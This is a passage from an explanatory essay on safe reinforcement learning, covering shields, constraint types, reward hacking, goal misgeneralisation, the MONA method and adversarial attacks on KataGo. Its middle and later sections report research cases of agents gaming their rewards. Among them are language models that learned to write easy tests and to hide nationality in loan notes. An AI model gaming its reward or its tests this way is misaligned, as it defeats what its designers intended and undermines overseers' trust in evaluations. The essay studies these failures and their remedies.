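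Other algorithms use no multiplier and instead adjust the policy directly to lower the cost whenever it gets too high. According to Goodall and colleagues, these algorithms stay within the limits more reliably in practice, but are harder to implement and take more computation. Their convergence proofs also need assumptions that are hard to satisfy.

### The form of the limit

A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and none in the rest has an expected cost of 1, so it exactly meets an expected-cost budget of 1. So does a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode. If a cost of 1 represents a scratched shelf and a cost of 100 represents an injured person, few warehouse managers would consider the two policies equally safe.

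| Limit | 100 in 1% of episodes | 1 in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total of at most 1 | Met | Met |
| At most a 0.5% chance of a total above 1 | Broken | Met |
| Total of at most 1 in the worst case | Broken | Met |
| At most 1 at every step | Broken if the 100 falls in one step, met if it is spread over 100 steps | Met |

An expected limit bounds only the average cost over many episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. A probabilistic limit controls how often episodes go wrong, but not how badly. If the permitted chance were 2%, the first policy would pass even if its rare cost were 10,000. A fleet that runs 1,000 episodes a day at a permitted chance of 0.5% can average five bad ones a day. Risk-sensitive limits are a compromise. One caps the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes, which is 100 for the first policy and 1 for the second.

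A worst-case limit covers every outcome the model allows, however unlikely. A limit on each step suits damage that happens in an instant. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque, where exceeding the maximum even once can ruin the hardware. But a limit on each step doesn't cap the total across steps, so a robot allowed one second in the walkway at each step could spend all day there.

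Discounting weakens any limit on total cost, just as it shrank the penalty for the blocked exit. Goodall and colleagues point out that a policy can lower its discounted cost by delaying violations.

These limits apply to the policy that training should produce, so they do not restrict what the agent does during training. Keeping an agent safe while it explores requires an additional mechanism based on some prior knowledge of the dangers. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews seven common forms of constraint, including some not covered here, and identifies two general problems into which the others can be converted, either exactly or by a stricter approximation.

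### How to build a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent should learn to save energy, but it is not told how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

The designer begins by writing the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds:

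```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))
∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

G means "at every moment" and X means "one second later". The rule has to be a safety property, which means that any violation can be detected after a finite time. "Never overflow" is a safety property, but "deliver the parcel eventually" is not, because an observer can never conclude that the parcel won't arrive. A shield of this kind can therefore prevent an agent from doing harm but cannot ensure that it completes its task.

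The next step is an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres a second flow in, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out at all times. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre a second when it is closed. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can leave out the heater.

A program then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game between the controller, which sets the valve, and the environment, which picks any flow within the stated ranges. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that never leaves the safe states, whatever the environment does. To find these states, the program first removes every state in which the tank is empty or full. It then removes each state from which no valve setting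 is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this step until no more states can be removed.

In the tank, a level of 98 litres is unsafe if the valve must stay open for another second, because the level could reach 100. A level of 96 is unsafe if the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and opening the valve at 94 is unsafe for the same reason, so the valve may open only at 93 litres or below. After the valve closes, the tank can lose up to 3 litres before the valve can open again, so it may not close below 4 litres. The game has 602 states.

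The last step puts the resulting shield between the agent and the valve. One version gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The other replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. If the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it shut.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a shield never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if no later choices could guarantee that the rule is kept in every environment that fits the abstraction. The proofs don't depend on how good the agent is, so they cover the first random moves of training as well as the final policy. The learning algorithm also keeps its own guarantees, because the environment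 and the shield together form another MDP.

The shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe actions that the shield replaces. If the agent receives the reward of the replacement action, trying to open the valve at 95 litres earns the same reward as leaving it shut. Even a penalty for each replaced action does not guarantee that the final policy makes no unsafe choices.

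### Shields that allow some risk

If a robot must rule out every possible collision, it may never be able to leave its dock, because a person could always step out from behind a shelf. A probabilistic shield permits a small total risk instead. It needs the transition probabilities, from which it computes for each state s the lowest achievable probability β*(s) of ever breaking the rule. The risk of an action a is then the average of this number over the states it may lead to:

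$$\beta(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta^*(s')$$

If a person steps into the walkway during one crossing in ten, and the robot then has at least a 5% chance of hitting them however it reacts, the risk per crossing is at least 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A shield that allowed every action with a risk of up to 0.005 would allow each of 200 crossings, which together have a 63% chance of at least one collision.

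One of Goodall and colleagues' schemes therefore keeps a running budget. If the budget for the whole shift is 0.01 and nobody appears, the first crossing leaves 0.005 and the second leaves nothing, so the shield blocks a third. If a person appears, the budget rises to cover the 5% risk that the robot can no longer avoid. The total probability of a collision stays within 1%.

This scheme is safe but can waste the budget, for example on two ordinary parcels just before an urgent one arrives. A more elaborate version also lets the agent choose how to divide the remaining risk among the situations that may follow. Goodall and colleagues state that this version keeps the guarantee and still allows the best policy within the budget.

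### Control barrier functions

Tanks with whole litres and warehouses with square cells suit a game with finitely many states. Speeds and angles vary continuously, and for these engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The controller may use only actions that satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

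where α is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts out positive it can shrink, but it never becomes negative.

Let h be the robot's distance from a person standing still, minus a margin of 1 metre, and let α be 10% per tenth of a second. At a distance of 5 metres, h is 4, and the robot may come up to 0.4 metres closer in the next tenth of a second, a speed of 4 metres a second. At 1.5 metres, it may approach at no more than 0.5 metres a second. If the policy's command would exceed this limit, a small optimisation finds the nearest command that satisfies the condition. Aaron Ames and colleagues published this combination of barrier functions and optimisation in 2016. Kushwaha and colleagues report that Richard Cheng and colleagues later used barrier functions with reinforcement learning to enforce limits on motors while the agent was still learning.

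Finding a suitable h is the difficult part. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If h does not account for this distance, the robot can reach a point where no available command satisfies the condition. A valid barrier function has to leave at least one permitted command in every safe state, just as the game solver keeps only tank states from which the controller can still win.

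### What the proofs assume

The tank shield's guarantee fails if the abstraction is wrong. If a new pump delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102 litres. Once the tank does something the abstraction rules out, a shield built exactly this way would also allow every action from then on. This is because the game counts such behaviour as a win for the controller, which only has to cope with environments that fit the model. An engineer would presumably add a fallback, such as shutting the inlet, but the proof doesn't cover it.

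A more cautious abstraction helps, but it restricts the agent more. If the designer allows for an inflow of up to 3 litres a second, the valve may open only when the tank holds 90 litres or less. If the designer allows for 5 litres a second, that limit falls to 84 litres. An abstraction that allowed for everything would leave no safe states. The system must also start in a safe state. A shield cannot prevent an overflow if it is switched on when the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has just opened.

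The guarantee also depends on correct perception. If the gauge reads 2 litres too low, the valve may open at a true level of 95 and the tank can overflow, even though the shield worked as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent in the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent received only the screen image, but the shield received the depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, a source of correct values that a real submarine lacks.

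The problem is worse when a neural network supplies the facts, as with the driving system that classified pedestrians as red lights. Marra and colleagues also describe a network that is given images of three digits and trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labeling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Probabilistic shields can allow for perception errors, but only if someone knows how often the errors happen and in which situations.

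The rule must also be complete. A shield that only keeps the robot from touching people does not stop it from leaving a pallet in front of the emergency exit. No proof can show that a rule covers everything that matters, because the proof takes the rule as given. The proof also does not cover changes to the rule or the surroundings after deployment, unless someone rebuilds the shield.

Goodall and colleagues relate the strength of a safety guarantee to what the designer knows. A designer who knows the safety-relevant dynamics exactly can guarantee safety with certainty or with a stated probability. A designer with only a cautious abstraction can give a worst-case guarantee, which holds even against an adversary. If the agent has to learn the model from data, the designer can claim at most high confidence, or a safety estimate checked against experience. I think most robots that work among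 people belong in this last category, since nobody has an exact model of how people walk.

### Why a valid plan can still fail

A proof that a symbolic plan is valid has the same limits. It shows that the plan works if the initial facts are true, every action has exactly the listed effects, and nothing else changes in the meantime. Any of these assumptions can be false in a warehouse. A worker may have moved the parcel out of aisle 7 since the last scan, the parcel may be too heavy for the gripper, which the action's preconditions don't cover, or the gripper may slip. Basic PDDL treats effects as certain, so a plan can be proved valid and still succeed only 82% of the time if each of its ten actions works 98% of the time.

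Robots can reduce the problem by rechecking the preconditions before each action and replanning when one no longer holds. This works well when a parcel is missing, but not when it is broken.

### How the computation grows

A robot on a warehouse floor of 20 by 20 cells can be in 400 positions. With one person on the floor, there are 160,000 combinations of positions, with two people 64 million, and with three 25.6 billion. If the designer knows the model, a linear program can solve a constrained MDP exactly by calculating how often the agent should take each action in each state. Goodall and colleagues put the practical limit of this method between about 10,000 and 100,000 states. The warehouse exceeds that limit with just one person on the floor. The removal procedure for safety games needs less computation per state, but it also has to visit every state.

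A rule can increase the total number of states because the shield must track any history the rule depends on. "Never touch a person" needs no memory, but "never block the exit for more than 60 seconds" needs a counter, which can multiply the number of states by about 60.

Abstraction, which leaves out details that do not affect safety, is the main way to keep safety models small. The shield for *Seaquest* tracks only the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers on board. In a Pac-Man example from Goodall and colleagues, each coin is either present or gone, so ten coins multiply the number of states by 1,024. The coins do not affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the safety model can omit them. With such small models, Alshiekh and colleagues computed their grid-world, car and water-tank shields in two seconds or less.

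The amount of computation needed for a longer horizon depends on the method. The removal procedure runs until nothing changes, so its result holds for an unlimited time. A limit such as "at most a 1% chance of a collision in the next hour" requires a separate calculation for each second of the hour, 3,600 in all. A program that looks ahead by trying every sequence of actions, with five actions possible at each step, has about 10 million sequences to check for 10 steps and about 95 trillion for 20.

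When the state space is too large or the dynamics are unknown, a shield can use a learned world model instead. It simulates many continuations of the proposed action and switches to a backup policy if too many of them break the rule. This works with camera images and doesn't need a hand-written abstraction, but it gives an estimate, not a proof. Even if the world model is perfect, a hundred simulated runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 3%.

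## Experiments in which agents pursue the wrong objective

Shields enforce rules and learning algorithms maximise rewards as written, even when the designer specified the wrong thing. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when an agent scores well on its stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training and then competently pursues it in a new situation.

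### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of specification gaming. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

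The horizon alone can determine whether such a loop earns more than finishing. Suppose a boat must choose at the start between the finish line and a lagoon that it can't leave. Finishing earns 50 points once, and looping earns 10 points every 5 steps. Finishing earns more over 20 steps (50 points to 40), but looping earns more over 200 steps (400 points to 50). The reward and the course are the same in both cases, so a designer who tests the boat only in short episodes would see nothing wrong.

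It is tempting to conclude that a lower discount factor would fix the boat. But discounting shrinks a distant finish as well as the later laps. If the finish is 20 steps away and γ = 0.95, finishing is worth 50 × 0.95²⁰, or 17.9 points, while looping forever is worth

$$\frac{10\gamma^5}{1-\gamma^5} = 34.2$$

With these numbers, looping has a higher discounted return than finishing at every discount factor γ. If the finish is only 5 steps away, finishing has the higher return whenever γ is below about 0.956. Lowering the discount factor therefore helps only if the intended goal is close enough.

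DeepMind (2020) traces the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to its goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that it does not if the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

$$\gamma\,\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$$

where φ, the potential, is any fixed number attached to each state. Let φ be minus the distance to the finish. The boat then earns points by getting closer and loses them again by going back, so a full circle earns nothing, apart from a small effect of discounting. The targets in CoastRunners paid again on every lap.

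### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the agent actually receives. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

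$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If J₁ is the proxy, a switch from π to π′ looks like progress but makes things worse.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more points than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are not hackable, because each extra point means one more clean room and the owner can lose at most the kitchen in exchange.

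This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, while another cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen. The attic-only policy has the higher proxy reward, 1 against 0.9, but the lower true reward, 1 against 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. For a finite set of policies that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks them exactly as the true reward does nor gives them all the same value, but a designer still has to find it.

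Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It treats two rewards as hackable even if no agent would ever find the policies on which they disagree. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, but this is not a practical concern. The theorem therefore shows that almost any simplified reward has a loophole, but experiments are needed to determine whether agents find it during training.

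### More capable agents, worse results

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small grid environments in which the agent receives a visible reward while researchers score it on a separate performance function. Two standard learning algorithms maximised the visible reward well but did poorly on the performance function wherever it differed from the reward. This was expected, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the difference.

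Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how an agent's capability affects reward hacking. They built four environments with nine faulty proxy rewards in total, and varied the size of the agent's network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine cases. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the weaker ones.

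In one case the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, while agents with larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and block the cars behind them, which left the motorway clear. If 17 cars travel at 20 metres a second and three stand still, the average speed is 17 metres a second. If all 20 cars merge and travel at 15, the average is 15, so blocking the ramp earns a higher reward even though the three stopped cars never finish their journeys.

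Pan and colleagues also found four cases in which the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability and the true reward fell sharply. Tests on a weak version of an agent may therefore not predict how a more capable version will behave. However, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice, because the researchers wrote the faulty rewards themselves to study them. A similar pattern occurs in language models, which according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) can learn to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective.

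### How often it happens

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to measure how often reward hacking occurs. They collected 15,247 training episodes from five learning algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and three environments built to provoke hacking. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The rate was 28.7% in the Atari games and 16.2% in the simulated robots.

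I wouldn't use 21.3% as a general rate. It depends on the choice of environments and on a broad definition of hacking, which includes a navigation agent taking an inefficient route. For the 13,091 episodes without expert labels, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacked if at least three of their six detectors flagged it, a method they admit is circular. The number of episodes is also puzzling. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds make 750 training runs, or about 20 episodes per run, yet they report that most hacking began between episodes 200 and 800. These figures are consistent only if they kept a small sample of each run.

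The detectors caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. Those figures imply that the detectors also flagged about 6% of the episodes without hacking. If an agent in real use hacked its reward in 1% of episodes, the same detectors would raise about seven false alarms for every correct one.

Another experiment, of 600 runs, varied the reward itself. Hacking fell most when the reward was closer to the true objective, which is almost true by definition. More surprisingly, hacking was 18.7% lower with frequent rewards than with rare ones, even though frequent rewards had led the boat to pursue the wrong objective. Both results can be right if frequent rewards reduce hacking when they track the goal and increase it when the agent can collect them without approaching the goal. The best combination of remedies reduced hacking by 54.6% and performance by 9.1%. Shihab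 and colleagues expect a worse trade-off outside their simulations.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly told by the scientists involved. Two come from experiments in which agents commanded armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. In one, the agents earned points for damage, including damage to shields that regenerate, so they let wounded enemies recover and then attacked them again. In the other, the agents were supposed to learn to win battles, but they learned to leave the area that the experiment controlled. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently on their behalf.

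Another anecdote is especially relevant to agents that plan with a learned world model. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom, where the task was to survive monsters that throw fireballs. The agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these moves would fail in the actual game. The world model was wrong in situations unlike its training data, and optimisation led the agent to those situations.

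Agents can also pursue the wrong objective when the reward is based on human judgments. In a 2017 experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged in which clip the hand came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

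Such a collection is good evidence that specification gaming takes many forms, and the first-hand detail helps other researchers recognise them. It can't show how often specification gaming happens, because researchers remember surprising runs, the editors picked from what they heard, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The same 26 stories could have come from a thousand training runs or a million. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI, which may well be true, but the anecdotes alone can't establish it.

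### A penalty for known tricks

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a remedy on a 5 by 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts every square that does not look dirty, so covering dirt earns as much reward as picking it up. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin. After 500 training episodes on the sensor's reward, the agent used two rugs and delivered no dirt to the bin.

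The remedy is based on the penalty method for constrained MDPs, with fixed penalties. The agent loses 2 points for each rug it uses and 2 points if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The sensor gives 1 point for a rug, so using one now loses 1 point overall. The agent trained this way used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches.

Osei also proves an exact relation. Any patch that stops looking dirty is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's grip, so

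$$\text{rise in sensor score} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

where the cost is the number of rugs plus any dirt still in the robot's grip at the end. If the designer imposed a hard cap of K on the cost, deliveries could fall short of the rise in the sensor score by at most K, in every single episode. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap.

The experiment provides limited evidence because it used one layout and one final run for each agent. The agent with the penalty also trained for 300 more episodes and drew half of every training batch from demonstrations of genuine cleaning, so the penalty may not explain the improvement. Osei reports that this agent never abandoned dirt, but also reports a cost of 1 with no rugs, which can only mean that the agent was still holding dirt when the run ended. The larger limitation is that the proof needs a complete list of ways to fool the sensor.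 This board has two, but in other environments designers may not know them all in advance. The researchers who trained the CoastRunners boat did not know about the lagoon until they watched the agent use it.

### Good rewards, wrong goals

Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the standard experiment on goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the source of the CoinRun result mentioned earlier. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the far right, avoiding pits and monsters on the way, but usually made no effort to collect the coin.

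The reward function was correct in both training and the new levels, since it rewarded only getting the coin. In training, however, an agent that ran to the right-hand end received just as much reward.

| Failure | Example | Is the agent skilled in the new situation? | Reward for the bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The boat circles in the lagoon | Yes | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Yes | Low |
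| Incompetence | The CoinRun agent falls into a pit | No | Low |

A designer can fix specification gaming by correcting the reward, but that wouldn't help in CoinRun, where the reward has no mistake. Incompetence is usually less dangerous, since an agent that can't find its way around rarely makes much progress toward a wrong goal. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not contain anything like an explicit aim.

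Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it collected far more than it could use.

They also tried to fix this by making the training levels more varied. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the levels made the agents miss it much less often. This is encouraging but slightly surprising, because an agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end still succeeds in the other 98% of levels, and so loses at most 2% of its reward. If the two goals led to different results in only one level in 10,000, the agent would lose at most 0.01%, and the ordinary noise of training could easily hide so small a loss.

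The designer must also know what to vary, and cannot randomise everything that happened to stay the same in training. In CoinRun the feature to vary is obvious, because the researchers put the coin in one place on purpose. In a warehouse, every parcel in training might have had a white label, or every urgent order might have come in the morning.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, gives further examples of agents that learn the wrong goal even though the specification is correct. In one, an agent collects apples on a board with monsters, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. The researchers trained it on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, so shields were nearly always useful. Lengthening the episodes was enough to expose the wrong goal, because the agent kept collecting shields after no monsters were left.

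In another example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and learned to do so by following an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and lost points. Shah and colleagues also found a mild version of this problem in a language model. After a few examples in which it asked for the values of unknown variables before doing a sum, the model asked a question even when there were no unknowns.

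Researchers chose or built the environments in these experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. The experiments show that it occurs in quite different systems, but, like the anecdotes about specification gaming, they do not show how often it happens.

More recent work has tried to find the revealing levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, replaces the usual training objective, average reward over all levels, with one based on regret, the gap between the best achievable reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs past a coin in an unusual place has high regret on that level, however rare such levels are. If training concentrates on the levels with the highest regret, a one-in-10,000 level can become common. The paper proves that an agent that nearly minimises its worst regret can't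 misgeneralise in the sense it defines, while an agent that nearly maximises its average reward can. In gridworld experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but they did not always find the policy the theory describes.

The best achievable reward is unknown on most levels, so these methods must estimate it. PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' scores. Dharna and colleagues report that its developers tried it on a simulated robot, with a third network applying forces to make the task harder. That network appeared to tell the two agents apart, and it pushed harder against the one that was supposed to be learning and made the task easy for the other. The measured gap grew but the training failed, which is a case of specification gaming in a method meant to remedy goal misgeneralisation.

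### Training for the next step only

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another remedy in 2025. It is called MONA, for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", and it shortens the horizon that training optimises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the whole discounted return that follows it. Under MONA it gets credit only for

$$r_t + A(s_t, a_t)$$

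where A is the approval of an overseer, who may be a person or another model. The overseer looks at the state and the proposed action and judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent goes through the whole task, the overseer scores every step, and the algorithm then makes the well-scored steps more likely. No reward from step 7 flows back to step 3. The agent can still follow a long plan, but each step of it has to make sense to the overseer in advance.

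One test environment is a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent gets a reward for every box, so it can gain more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing others into the hole undetected. If this gives it 2 points instead of 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the extra point to blocking the camera, and the agent learns to do it. Under MONA, blocking the camera is rewarded only if the overseer approves of it, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve.

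The other two environments used language models and had two steps each. In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. In the loan task, the model wrote notes on an applicant and then made a decision. The reward favoured some nationalities, although the notes were not supposed to mention nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to include nationality in the notes in a hidden form.

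MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three environments. In the programming task, MONA's programs scored lower on the observed reward but were correct more often. So most of the performance lost in these tests had come from unwanted behavior. But the tests are small, and the researchers designed each one around a multi-step hack they already knew about.

The loss in performance should be greater wherever the agent could find good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked so wrong that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. An overseer who approved only moves that looked sensible would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Overseers also have to judge every step, which is slow and expensive if they are people. If they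 start basing their approval on outcomes, their scores give the agent a long-term incentive again.

MONA does not prevent some failures. Covering a patch of dirt with a rug is rewarded in a single step, so a shorter horizon does not discourage it, and the designer has to rely on the overseer to object. MONA would not have helped the CoinRun agent either, because the steps towards the coin that an overseer would have approved were also the steps towards the end of the level.

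## Adversarial tests and internal inspection of trained planners

The CoinRun agent failed because it had learned the wrong goal, but an agent with the right goal and a superhuman record can also fail badly in some states. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play (beating strong opponents) from perfect play (choosing an optimal move in every legal position). A win rate measures only superhuman play, because ordinary games reach a tiny share of the possible positions.

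### An opponent trained to find mistakes

KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a tree search. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights and could make only legal moves. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

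The first adversary found a trick that made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring and captured it. It also beat the unpatched program:

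| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Search clearly helps, but at that setting a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Search also uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network misjudges the rings. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

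The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, studied its games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

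### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game, but after more training it won 47% of its games against a defended version of KataGo with 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a later version of this defence and two alternatives in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

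The later version had more than twice as much training on ring positions. A newly trained adversary still beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, in 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from this attack to the training data, but another adversary then won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which didn't need a ring, induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its attack worked less well against deeper search.

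Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The final KataGo beat all earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the defended program's computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

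The remaining defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go at roughly the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may never have to learn about rings.

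Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a better result with a network that mixes both designs. Starting from 24 recorded ring positions, the original adversary beat their convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. All three defences that Tseng and colleagues studied also did well against the original adversary, so this result is weak evidence of how the mixed network would fare against a new one.

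### Rare states without an opponent

A warehouse robot operator might consider these results irrelevant, since nobody is training a program to trap the robots. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the research team's summary for a general audience, acknowledges that such ring positions rarely occur in human games. One commenter called the result a curiosity at best and expected new training to fix it, an expectation that looks too optimistic after three defences. But the point about rarity is fair, because someone who practises with KataGo has little reason to worry if a fatal position comes up in one ordinary game in a million.

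Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did. If an agent reached a vulnerable state in one game in a million, 100,000 test games would have a 90% chance of missing it. Someone certifying an agent therefore can't use ordinary testing to determine whether it has no such states or many. The frequency can also change after testing, for example when a new shelf layout turns a once-a-decade traffic jam into a daily one.

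The Go experiments show that skill far above human level, a perfect model of the rules and a deep search don't rule out fatal states, even together. They don't measure how many such states a robot's policy has. A planning agent can also reach rare states without any opponent, because its own search may lead it there.

### When search exploits the world model

A planner with a learned world model picks the plan with the best predicted result. This favours good plans, but also plans whose results the model overestimates.

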